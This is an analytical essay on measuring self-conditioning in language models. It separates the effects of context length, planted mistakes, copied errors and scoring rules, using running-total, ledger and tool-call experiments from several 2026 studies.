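| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% |

Scores on this test have improved quickly but unevenly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 18.5% with a million tokens. Opus 4.7 scored far below its predecessor, while GPT-6 Astra's score hardly drops as the context grows.

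Length has also stopped lowering scores on some other tests, at least over shorter ranges. In *Merlin* (2026), a study of removing duplicate text, a Gemini model scored 100% on a RULER retrieval task with several needles at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Adding steps doesn't always reduce accuracy either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of simple deductions. Most of the models stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and all the instruction-tuned ones were still perfect at 128.

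MRCR and RULER's needle tasks mainly test whether a model can find text. Llama could find and recite MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens but answered far fewer of them correctly than in short contexts, so a perfect retrieval score for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that it can reason equally well at every length. Testing that would require repeating Du and colleagues' experiments on it.

### When the answer runs out of room

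Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which adds another confound. A longer context can lead to longer reasoning, and the model may reach its output limit before it answers. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), reaching the output limit was the main cause of failure across models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A higher limit improved GPT-5.4's results. When the researchers raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for five questions on which Opus had run out, it ran out again on some and refused to answer others after writing 50,000–60,000 tokens.

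How the experimenter counts answers cut off by the output limit can reverse a result. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count matching records in texts of 17 lengths, from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, with one record to find, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 cases without written reasoning and in 14 of 30 with it. But 12 of the answers with reasoning had hit the output limit of 4,096 tokens. Counting those as errors gives 47% with reasoning, against 73% without. Leaving them out gives 78% with reasoning, which makes it look slightly better. Neither choice is neutral, because the cases that reach the limit are probably harder than the rest. An experimenter should keep the output limit the same at every length and report unfinished answers separately.

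The same study shows that testing two lengths isn't enough. When Gemma-4-31B had to count 20 records without writing out its reasoning, it gave 0 correct answers out of 30 at 5,000 tokens, 21 at 8,000 and 0 at 15,000. Testing only the first two lengths would suggest that longer contexts help.

### Why the length effect has to come from the same experiment

A study of self-conditioning needs a value for the length effect, but published results vary too much to provide one. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed 6,550 questions with four models and found that length lowers performance more when the evidence is broad or scattered across the text. Even the direction of an effect can differ between models. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, had seven models copy out a text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. As the list grew longer,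 three models became better at keeping their place in the text, two became worse, and two showed no clear change.

The token range matters just as much. With whitespace between the evidence and the question, Llama lost 5 points on VarSum at 3,750 tokens and 48 at 30,000. Suppose the same model loses 30 points on VarSum with a 3,750-token history that contains mistakes. If whitespace is a fair stand-in for a correct history, subtracting the 5 points leaves 25 for the mistakes. Subtracting the 48 points from the longer test would give -18, and subtracting the 7 points Llama lost on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens would give 23, which is close to 25 only by luck. The length effect should therefore be measured on the same task and model, and over the same range of tokens, as the test of self-conditioning.

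## Comparing a correct history with one that contains mistakes

In a single experiment, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Sinha and colleagues measured both the effect of context length and the effect of mistakes at turn 100 of the running-total task. They filled in the model's earlier answers themselves so they could control how many were wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed this experiment along with other results in which errors seem to raise the chance of further errors. They describe it as the closest to an intervention and the others as observational.

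### How the experiment works

Each run draws words at random from the dictionary, so words can repeat. The model must write only the new total, inside answer tags, so each earlier turn leaves just one number in the context that could be right or wrong.

Sinha and colleagues replaced those numbers with totals of their own in the same format. With an injected error rate of 0, all 99 totals before turn 100 are correct, and with a rate of 0.2, about 20 are wrong. The model then answers the 100th message, and its turn accuracy there is A(100, e).

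As before, A(1) − A(100, 0) is the length effect, and any further fall as e rises counts as self-conditioning.

The edit would be much harder to make cleanly if the model wrote out its working, because changing only the final number would leave correct working next to a wrong answer. That contradiction might itself affect the model's behavior. Sinha and colleagues also used a program to generate flawed working for the Gemma3 models, and accuracy still fell as the error rate rose. But a mistake could lie in either the lookup or the addition, and they concluded that controlling the type, frequency and position of such mistakes would make the experiment intractable.

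Even with bare numbers, "error rate" can mean two things. The correct totals for the words in the first example are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

| Kind of error | Totals in the history | Wrong totals | Wrong updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 88, 67, −7, −39 | 1 | 2 |
| Lasting | 88, 67, 3, −29 | 3 | 1 |

An isolated error in a total makes two updates wrong, the one that moves away from the true total and the one that returns to it. If each total is independently wrong with probability e, an update looks right only when the totals before and after it are both correct, which happens with probability (1 − e)². At e = 0.2, 36% of the updates look wrong. If errors instead carry forward into later totals, a history in which 20% of the updates are wrong has almost no correct totals after the first dozen turns. Sinha and colleagues describe the edit only as output histories with a chosen error rate,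 which fits either kind of error. A replication should report both the share of totals that are wrong and the share of updates that are wrong.

### What happened at turn 100

Sinha and colleagues found both effects. With an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the injected error rate rose. They plot these accuracies but give no percentages in the text, so it is hard to state exactly how much of the loss comes from context length and how much from earlier mistakes. They do say that accuracy at turn 100 was much higher with a fully correct history.

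Larger models coped better with long contexts, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. On an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 improved consistently with size. They also tested three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, again without written reasoning. All three were near-perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers grew.

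The number of runs limits how precisely "near-perfect" accuracy can be measured. The smaller models had 100 runs each, but the largest had only 20 to 50 because of cost. A model that gets all 20 runs right could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, and one that gets all 50 right could have a rate as high as 6% (one-sided 95% limits). A small length effect could therefore remain in the largest models. The gaps between conditions are also uncertain. With 50 independent runs in each condition, a fall from 95% to 85% has a standard error of about 6 points. A steady decline across several error rates and several models is better evidence than any single gap.

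### Why length alone can't explain it

If only length mattered, accuracy should be the same after a history of 99 correct totals as after one with some wrong totals among the 99. Both histories contain the same messages and the same number of replies, and they should have nearly the same number of tokens. The accuracies differ, so the content of the replies must matter.

Editing the history also removes the main problem with logs, because the experimenters choose how many mistakes it contains, regardless of how hard the run is.

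The three largest models give the strongest evidence that earlier mistakes do harm, because a hundred turns barely lowered their performance when the earlier answers were correct. With smaller models, the length of the context could account for most of the harm, and the mistakes might add only a little. Mistakes may do damage only when the context is long, but in that case they would still be part of the cause.

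An appendix to the same paper gives further reason to doubt that length alone explains the decline in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed near-perfect at looking up words in the dictionary and at adding numbers when each was tested separately, even as the conversation grew. When a model received each value directly and had to add it to its previous total, accuracy slowly declined, though less than in the full task. They conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in keeping and updating the total.

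Serval found something similar in the 400-step ledger task. Qwen3-8B had to write a counter that rose by one at each step, and it made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, with contexts of up to 24,401 tokens. A counter is much easier to maintain than a running total, so the result doesn't contradict the decline in the running-total task. But it shows that a model that small can copy a value forward correctly for hundreds of turns.

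### Size delays the first mistake

Larger models also lasted longer in unedited runs. Every model except the two with 4 billion parameters answered the first turn perfectly, but the gap between small and large models widened as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits that average out errors. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers from Gemma3-12B and taking the majority, but the improvement was minimal, so majority voting didn't reproduce the advantage of size.

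Larger models can have this advantage even if self-conditioning affects them just as strongly, because a model that rarely makes a first mistake rarely has a faulty history to continue. When the histories are edited to give every model the same mistakes, size no longer helps in the same way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because larger models are better at continuing a text in the most likely way, even when that means making more mistakes.

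Serval partly tests whether larger models do better when the history contains few mistakes. In the ledger task, the model also had to recognise records it had already seen. After step 173, counting only runs with no earlier error of this kind, Qwen3-8B made 18 errors in 1,402 steps, the 14-billion-parameter model made 5 in 3,223, and the 32-billion-parameter model made 2 in 4,344. Those histories could still contain other kinds of mistake.

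The results support the claim that size alone doesn't remove self-conditioning. Whether self-conditioning grows or shrinks with model size depends on how it is measured, so any claim about this should name the measure. Suppose mistakes lower a small model's accuracy from 70% to 50% and a large model's from 99% to 89%. The small model loses twice as many percentage points, but its error rate rises by two thirds, from 30% to 50%, while the large model's becomes eleven times as high, from 1% to 11%.

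### Ninety-nine correct examples

An error-free history gives the model 99 correct examples of the task, and models learn from examples in their context. These examples could offset some of the harm from length. If they do, A(1) − A(100, 0) understates the length effect, and the gap between the correct and the faulty history includes the loss of good examples as well as any harm from bad ones.

The remedy is a third condition, in which neutral filler takes the place of the earlier answers. Call the accuracy in this condition A(100, N), and suppose it is 0.86 in the invented example from the first section, where A(1) = 0.98, A(100, 0) = 0.90 and A(100, 0.2) = 0.80. Then

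A(1) − A(100, N) = 0.98 − 0.86 = 0.12

A(100, 0) − A(100, N) = 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04

A(100, N) − A(100, 0.2) = 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06

Length now accounts for a drop of 12 points instead of 8, and correct answers recover 4 of those 12 points. The faulty history is only 6 points worse than filler, but 10 points worse than a correct history. An engineer could therefore hope to recover about 6 points by blanking out the faulty history, or 10 by correcting it.

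If A(100, N) were 0.80, the faulty history would do no more harm than filler, and the whole gap between the correct and the faulty history could come from losing correct examples. The steady decline with the error rate doesn't exclude this, since every added mistake also removes a correct example. The near-perfect scores of the largest models don't exclude it either, because correct examples could be raising those scores.

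That extreme case seems unlikely. Nearly all the models were perfect at turn 1 with only a few worked examples, so they had little left to learn about the task itself from more examples. More examples may help more with the format. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a whole sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the answer tags, which Sinha and colleagues counted as an error. Seeing 99 well-formed replies should make that less common. But the faulty histories are equally well formed, so better formatting would raise accuracy in both conditions and couldn't explain much of the gap between them. We can only guess how much of the gap the correct totals do explain until someone runs the neutral condition.

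Studies of ordinary conversation suggest that the objection is sound for some tasks. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, compares conversations in which the model wrote its own earlier replies with ones in which GPT-5.5 wrote them, and with ones that kept only the user's messages. On one of its six dimensions, the benefit of the GPT-5.5 replies disappeared when the researchers removed them. The researchers attribute this benefit to good replies restating conditions the user mentioned only in passing, which helps the model keep to them. Elsewhere, the main problem was contamination from the model's own intermediate replies. Removing replies also shortens the conversation, so this comparison is itself confounded by length.

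### Building a neutral condition

Neutral filler is hard to design for this task because each reply carries the running total. If filler replaced all 99 replies, the model would have to add up 100 values in one step. Without written reasoning, even the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested failed to add more than six values in a single turn. The experimenter therefore has to keep the correct total at turn 99 and replace only the first 98 replies. For a fair comparison, the total at turn 99 should also be correct in the condition with mistakes. The right answer at turn 100 is then the same in every condition, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how to score a model that returns to the true total after a wrong one.

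The filler should be as long as the replies it replaces. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* repeats a neutral reply until it has as many words, separated by spaces, as the original. That works for long replies, but here "4" and "−571" would each count as one word, so an experimenter should count tokens instead.

In a later test of the ledger task, Serval shows why it is useful to match neutral text by token count. With an irrelevant block of text before each message, the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the count followed the block, it went wrong in none. When neutral text with the same number of tokens replaced the reminder, it went wrong in 19, so the extra length can't explain the repair. The extra length might do a little harm, but the difference between 15 and 19 runs is too small to tell.

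Filler can also change what the model writes later. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped writing any, even though they were still instructed to. After 98 replies of filler, a model may well answer the 100th message with filler too, and the experimenter would record that as a failed update. The experimenter can reduce this risk by explicitly requesting filler in the first 98 messages, or by putting the same amount of blank text before the dictionary and shortening the conversation to a few turns, although the second option changes the turn structure. If the two versions give similar accuracies, the choice of filler probably matters little.

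### Planted mistakes and real ones

The experimenter chooses the wrong answers in this experiment, and they may differ from the mistakes a model makes. For example, the dictionary's values have a standard deviation of about 57, so after 99 turns the total will typically be about 570 away from zero. A planted total of 12 among totals around 600 would stand out, and a model might ignore it or become confused by it, whereas a planted total that is wrong by 10 looks like an ordinary mistake. A model's real mistakes may also come in clusters, such as after a difficult addition, and some of them are formatting failures, which the planted histories leave out.

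It isn't obvious whether a planted mistake or the model's own does more harm. The model has no memory of having written a reply apart from the text in its context, so a planted mistake can work in the same way as a real one. But a real mistake is also one to which the model gave a fairly high probability, which could make it easier to repeat. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) has a design that could settle this. It takes answers to factual questions, finds the point where each first goes wrong, and compares what follows the model's own error, a different but plausible error, and the correct answer. It then measures whether the rest of the reply contains further errors.

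An equivalent test is easy to do with the running total. The experimenter runs the model many times, collects the wrong totals it produces, and plants them in one set of histories. A second set has random wrong totals at the same turns. If accuracy at turn 100 is the same in both sets, random errors are a fair substitute for the model's own.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) covers both kinds of error in a different setting. It tests models after 2, 5 or 10 wrong replies in the model's earlier turns, and separately lets models make several attempts at a problem with their own mistakes still in the context. Accuracy with an error-free context was not strongly correlated with accuracy after errors, so an experimenter can't infer one from the other.

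### Share, count and recency

At a fixed injected error rate, the number of mistakes grows with the length of the history. At a rate of 0.2, the history contains about 4 mistakes by turn 20 and about 20 by turn 100. If a plot of accuracy against turn number shows a drop between those turns, the cause may be the longer text or the 16 extra mistakes. The main comparison avoids this problem because it varies the error rate while keeping the turn fixed at 100.

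The number of mistakes is their share of the earlier answers multiplied by the number of earlier answers, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. Two comparisons help to separate them. One keeps the share at about a fifth, with 4 mistakes before turn 20 and 20 before turn 100. The other keeps the number of mistakes at 4, which lowers the share to about 4% at turn 100. If 4 mistakes do as much harm at turn 100 as at turn 20, their number probably matters more than their share. If they do almost no harm at turn 100, where the other 95 answers are correct, the model may be responding to how typical a mistake looks, as the in-context learning explanation would suggest.

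Recency should be tested separately, because four mistakes at turns 1 to 4 and four at turns 95 to 98 can have different effects even though the number of mistakes, their share of the history and its length are the same. The later mistakes may do more damage because they are close to the next question, or because they suggest that the current total is unreliable. Placing mistakes at random averages over these positions. At an error rate of 0.2, it also makes the most recent total wrong in about a fifth of the runs, and those runs may account for a large part of the loss. Keeping the total at turn 99 correct in every run would show how much loss remains when the most recent total is right.

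### Runs longer than 100 turns

Another plot in the paper's appendix shows longer runs of models that do very well at 100 turns, and their turn accuracy keeps dropping. In the caption, Sinha and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning. But neither the caption nor the accompanying text mentions a test with an error-free history at those lengths. Without one, the decline could be due to the longer context, the models' own earlier mistakes, or both. The near-perfect results on correct histories are from turn 100, so they can't establish that accuracy would stay as high at turn 500 or turn 1,000.

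Self-conditioning also can't explain the first mistake in each of these runs, but a slow length effect could. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate after d correct steps as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which attention still keeps track of the state reliably. With ε₀ = 0 and γ / L = 0.0001, values chosen only for illustration, accuracy on a correct history is 99% at turn 100 and 90% at turn 1,000. A study of 20 to 50 runs would call the first figure near-perfect. The accuracy curve would then fall throughout a long run even if no mistake ever influenced a later one.

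*The Deterministic Horizon* also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, so it doesn't claim that depth is the only cause. Dividing the decline in the longer runs between depth and earlier mistakes would require correcting the history at a few late turns, perhaps 300, 500 and 1,000, and measuring accuracy there. The difference from the ordinary run at the same turn would estimate the effect of the accumulated mistakes, though it would also include any help that the correct examples give.

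### Two lengths and three histories

Testing three kinds of history at each of two lengths answers most of these objections. In the table, every history ends with the correct total, the wrong totals are isolated, and the accuracies are invented.

| Earlier answers | Tested at turn 20 | Tested at turn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19 correct totals: 97% | 99 correct totals: 90% |
| Neutral | 18 fillers, then the correct total: 95% | 98 fillers, then the correct total: 86% |
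| Faulty | 4 wrong among the first 18: 92% | 20 wrong among the first 98: 80% |

The neutral row shows a length effect of 9 points, measured without mistakes or many correct examples in the history. Compared with this neutral filler, correct answers help by 2 points at turn 20 and 4 at turn 100. Mistakes hurt by 3 points at turn 20 and 6 at turn 100, so in this example they do more harm when there is more text. An experiment at turn 100 alone would not show this difference. An extra condition with only 4 mistakes before turn 100 would test whether the larger number of mistakes explains the additional harm.

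Such an interaction takes many runs to detect. With the invented accuracies and 100 independent runs in each cell, the extra 3 points have a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 1,800 runs per cell. Using the same words and values in all three rows should lower the number of runs needed, because the final addition would then be equally difficult in every row. The replies are only a few tokens long, so most of the computation goes into reading the histories.

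### Tests since the original experiment

The largest models in the experiment date from 2025, and nobody seems to have directly replicated it on the leading models of 2026. A replication would be valuable, particularly since Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The later studies that come closest change the task or leave out the edited histories.

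Serval published the nearest follow-up in October 2026, but used Qwen3-8B, another model from 2025, without written reasoning. One exploratory analysis counts failures to classify a record correctly as old or new, but only up to the first mistake of any kind in each run, so the preceding history is always error-free without any editing. On one machine, the failure rate rose from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 afterwards. On a second machine, it rose from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414. Mistakes in the history can't have caused those increases, but the evidence is weak because each machine had only five late errors. The cause could be the longer context, the greater number of records to remember, or the longer gaps between repeats. Serval also planted a wrong counter value in 20 runs, and the model went on counting from it in every run, but this carries over the planted error and needn't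 involve any new mistake.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has models compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on the one before. The paper presents its result as evidence against the pessimism about long tasks that it finds in Sinha and colleagues and in work on long contexts. Success over 196 dependent steps shows that errors need not accumulate quickly. But self-conditioning has little chance to appear when a model makes few mistakes, so a long successful run doesn't show how the same model would behave after 20 wrong answers.

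Agents pose a further difficulty because their mistakes can change files or databases as well as the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from injected histories with no external environment for a mistake to change. In the running-total task, correcting the history corrects everything the mistake affected.

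## Telling carried-over, copied and new errors apart

Suppose an assistant that keeps a company's books records a customer's tax rate as 12%, although the contract in its context gives 20%. It may then use 12% in every later invoice but do the arithmetic correctly. When someone asks for the rate again, it may repeat 12% instead of checking the contract. Or it may start making more addition errors in unrelated invoices.

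The invoices at 12% contain a *carried-over error*, a wrong value from an earlier turn that later answers keep using, although the model does each new step correctly. The repeated answer of 12% is a copied error, and the faulty additions are new errors. Self-conditioning in the strict sense is a rise in the rate of new errors, because only then has the model become worse at the work itself. A single answer is often enough to identify a carried-over or copied error, but detecting self-conditioning requires comparing rates, since a model with a clean history also makes new errors.

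Correcting the recorded rate should stop the wrong invoices, but it may have no effect on the addition errors if dozens of other mistakes remain in the context.

### What the scoring rule counts

Suppose the true running total is 570, the model's last reply was 580, and the next word is worth 20. An experimenter could check whether the model added 20 to its last total, giving 600 (the update rule), or reached the new true total, 590 (the true-total rule).

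| Answer | What the model probably did | Update rule | True-total rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Added 20 to its last total | Right | Wrong |
| 590 | Found the true total | Wrong | Right |
| 580 | Copied its last answer | Wrong | Wrong |
| 603 | Made a new mistake | Wrong | Wrong |

Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy uses the update rule. It doesn't penalize a carried-over error, but it also marks 590 as wrong, even though the model has just corrected its mistake. This affects only one turn, because the next update starts from the corrected total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task accuracy doesn't account for self-correction. Their definition of turn accuracy doesn't account for it either.

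Either rule can make self-conditioning appear where there is none. Suppose a model gets 95% of its updates right whatever the history contains. The experimenter makes a random fifth of the earlier totals wrong, so the last total is wrong in a fifth of the runs. If the model always builds on the last total, it scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% under the true-total rule, compared with 95% on a correct history. A second model that gives the true total 95% of the time, regardless of errors in the history, also scores 76% under the update rule. Both models appear to lose 19 points to earlier mistakes, but neither makes more slips than it does on a correct history. A rule that accepts both 600 and 590 would give each model 95%.

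Keeping the latest total correct avoids this problem in an edited history. Experimenters can't do this in an ordinary run, so it is better to record which kind of answer the model gave than just whether it passed or failed.

One result from Sinha and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the update rule. Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model that doesn't use the earlier totals has to add up all 100 values itself. If it does so correctly, it gives the true total, which is wrong under the update rule because the total at turn 99 was wrong. Its accuracy should then be close to zero. Either Sinha and colleagues counted the true total as correct, or the models did start from the previous answer.

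The source code that Sinha and colleagues supplied with the paper should settle the question, which also matters for the models without reasoning. If the code counts only the true total as correct, part of those models' apparent self-conditioning could be carried-over error.

### A ledger with three scores

Some tasks make kinds of error easier to tell apart because each answer has several parts. In the 400-step ledger that Serval designed, each message contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model replies with one line containing a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead.

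Serval separately scored the counter, the recognition of duplicates, and local processing (getting the code and the sum right) at every step. The model's replies, including the wrong ones, stayed in the history.

In the 20 ordinary runs where Qwen3-8B made no counter errors, the hazard of a local processing error stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The hazard of a duplicate recognition error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

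Part of that rise comes from harder cases rather than a general loss of accuracy. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it got no worse at these. It missed 28 of 160 duplicates that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, and such long gaps can only occur later in a run. False alarms increased sharply, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, but by then the model had also seen many more codes that it could confuse with a new one.

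### How an error starts and why it lasts

Serval also placed a block of text before each record. One block listed the codes the model had already seen, and another contained irrelevant prose and invented codes. Each block appeared only in the current message, so the blocks didn't accumulate in the history. The results come from the machine that Serval treats as the main source for this test.

| Text before each record | Median prompt at step 100 | Runs with a counter error | Counter hazard per step |
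|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,860.5 tokens | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Codes already seen | 6,250 tokens | 20 of 20 | 1.9% |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 6,668 tokens | 20 of 20 | 0.71% |

A second machine gave the same result for the irrelevant block, with counter errors in all 20 runs. Total length is a poor explanation for this, because at a steady rate of growth the prompts without a block would pass 6,668 tokens about 15 steps later, and in those runs the counter stayed correct up to step 400. The shorter block also led to errors sooner, with the first counter error at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the longer block. The difference in hazard between the two blocks is significant under only the more lenient of Serval's two corrections for multiple testing. The distance between the last counter and the next reply can't explain the difference between the blocks either,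 since the shorter block adds less distance.

Serval suspected that the list did more damage because its codes were relevant to the task. To test this, Serval replaced them with codes that never occurred in the ledger and kept the layout and length almost identical. The counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list. The estimate was too imprecise to show that the two lists were equally harmful, but it didn't support the idea that relevance matters, so Serval withdrew that explanation. The layout of the list may confuse the model, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

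A wrong counter also persists when there is no block. In the 20 runs with a planted counter value 10 too high, the model was still counting from that value 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, after a median of one step.

These are carried-over errors, and they can make the error count in an ordinary log alarmingly high. With the irrelevant block, 5,072 of 8,000 lines (63%) had a wrong counter. The hazard of 0.71% implies that the first error came after about 140 steps on average, which leaves roughly 5,200 lines from the first error onwards, nearly all of them wrong. One uncorrected error in each run would be enough to produce a total this high.

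Someone who compared each line only with the true count would find that a wrong line almost always follows another wrong line, and could mistake this for extreme self-conditioning. A proper test would compare how often the model skips or repeats a number before and after its first error. Serval reports hazards only up to the first error, but it also published the logs, so others could make this comparison.

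The added text can therefore cause an error that then persists because it is in the history. Removing the block after the first error probably wouldn't restore the correct count, because the planted error persisted without any block. Correcting the count but leaving the block in place doesn't remove the cause of the next error. Serval tried this with a single reminder after the first error, while the irrelevant block continued. Of 15 runs with an error, 5 never returned to the correct count. Another 8 stayed correct for at least five steps, but 4 of those went wrong again later.

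### Errors hidden by a single label

Serval's original scoring program gave each line only one label and checked the counter before the code and sum. Once the counter was off, the program labelled any later line that had a wrong counter as a counter error, even if the sum was wrong too. After an external review identified the problem, Serval rescored each part of every step separately.

On the main machine, the old labels hid 38 of 43 local processing errors with the list of seen codes, 22 of 44 with the irrelevant block, and none without a block. The old scoring therefore made the list look helpful. The hazard for local processing errors appeared to fall from 0.43% without a block to 0.08% with the list (p = 0.0002). Under the new scoring, it was 0.45% without a block and 0.52% with the list (p = 0.71).

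The same flaw could hide self-conditioning. If a wrong counter conceals every later mistake in the sums, the model will seem to make few new errors after its first one.

The corrected scores also allow a rough test of self-conditioning, although Serval doesn't present them that way. A wrong counter doesn't give the model a wrong value to carry into a sum or a wrong sum to copy, so if the sums get worse once the history is full of wrong counters, the model has become less accurate in general. With the irrelevant block, 63% of lines had a wrong counter, yet the error rate for local processing was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% in the runs without a block.

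This is weak evidence against a large effect. The results on the second machine are compatible with a rise of about 60% in local processing errors. The comparison also changes the added text and the mistakes together. A counter that is 10 too high but rises by one each time may not look like careless work, so it might have less influence than a history of scattered errors.

Serval is the paper's only author, and the evidence comes from one artificial task, in French, with small Qwen3 models that answered without written reasoning. Replicating the main results on a second machine and registering the follow-up tests in advance make the findings more credible. But the counter's failure rate didn't fall steadily as model size increased. Without a block, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, in none with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, and in 2 with the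 32-billion-parameter model.

### When there is a wrong answer to copy

In the ledger, the correct counter changes at every step, so the model can't succeed by repeating its last line. But when a later question repeats an earlier one, the model can copy an earlier wrong answer. In *Pigeonholing*, the researchers asked a question, inserted a wrong reply under the assistant's name, repeated both up to ten times, and then asked the question once more. In a separate condition with no earlier turns, the user suggested the wrong answer in the same message as the question.

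The abstract reports performance drops of 38–40%. These are relative losses averaged over three models and two kinds of task, and the averages hide large differences. The accuracies on 43 spatial reasoning problems were as follows.

| Model | No wrong answer | Two wrong replies from the assistant | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
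| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The average relative loss was 37% (about 20 percentage points) for the assistant's mistakes and 39% (about 22 points) for the user's. On programming problems, the relative loss was 36% after five wrong replies from the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. But each model had failed these problems on its first try, so a small drop in the number solved could be a large relative loss.

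Models differ in whether their own mistakes harm them more than the user's do. GPT-4.1 and Gemini did slightly worse after the assistant's mistakes than after the user's, while Sonnet did clearly worse after the user's. Three smaller models also did worse on average after one mistake from the user than after one from the assistant. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 65.1% to 50.0% after the user's mistake but only to 58.8% after the assistant's.

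These comparisons change the mistake's position and wording as well as its speaker. The user's mistake is right next to the final question and comes with the words "I think", while the assistant's mistake is in an earlier turn. A cleaner test would put the same words in the same earlier turn and change only whether they are attributed to the user or the assistant.

Some of the mistakes attributed to the assistant were not the model's own. In the spatial problems, the researchers normally planted the model's most common wrong answer, but they used a random number if the model had made no mistakes. In the multiple-choice tests, they planted a random wrong option. The results show that a model can follow an error it would rarely have made, as long as the error is attributed to it.

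### More copying without more new errors

In the three smaller models, average accuracy fell by a further 8.5 to 10.3 percentage points as the number of wrong replies rose from one to five. The abstract's figure of an additional 14% or more is this loss as a share of each model's accuracy without mistakes.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, most of the wrong answers were copies. After five wrong replies, 90.5% of Qwen3-4B's errors matched the planted answer. We can use this figure to estimate whether other errors also became more common.

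Without any mistakes in the context, Qwen3-4B got 40.9% of the questions right and 59.1% wrong. A wrong option chosen at random would match the model's own wrong answer one time in three, so errors that don't match the planted option make up about

59.1% × 2/3 = 39% of all answers.

After five wrong replies, the model got only 15.2% right and 84.8% wrong. The errors that weren't copies then made up

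84.8% × (1 − 0.905) = 8% of all answers.

The estimate is rough because the two results come from runs with slightly different sampling settings. But the model made many more errors in total and far fewer errors that weren't copies. Copying would produce this pattern, which gives no sign that the model had become less accurate in general.

A model can copy correct solutions as well as mistakes. For five programming problems, the researchers planted a correct but unusual solution in the assistant's earlier replies. On three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave a matching solution in all 50 attempts, which it had never done without the example.

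Five wrong replies also take up more space than one, so length and mistakes again increase together. The researchers also tested equally long histories with correct answers, but for these they report only how widely the model's answers varied, not how accurate they were. For Qwen3-4B, the entropy of the answers (a measure of their spread, at most 2 bits here) fell from 0.78 to 0.07 bits after five wrong replies and to 0.12 after five correct ones, so the model settled on one answer almost as firmly in both cases.

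Even if the researchers had reported accuracy, a correct history would be a poor control for length because it reveals the answer to the final question. Neutral replies of the same length would be a better control. Length is unlikely to explain much of the effect in short conversations, especially when nine in ten errors match the planted answer, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributes.

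### Why small agents repeat a failed call

An agent that uses tools can copy its own failed action. When a tool call fails, the software that runs the agent usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

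Gumaan planted a failed call and compared the model's probability of writing it before and after the failure entered the context:

G = log P(call | context before the failure) − log P(call | context with the failure).

A positive G means that the record discourages repetition. In a simulated office with twelve tools, G was negative for every model, averaging −17.4 natural-log units (nats), so the record encouraged repetition. Across this task and one on repairing short Python programs, the effect comes to about one nat per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by about 2.8. When Gumaan considered only four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

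The models differed in how often this would change their behaviour. If the agent always chose the most likely next token, it would write the planted failed call again in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 27% to 43%. One Qwen model would repeat the call in 3% of cases, and the other Qwen model and the Llama model never would.

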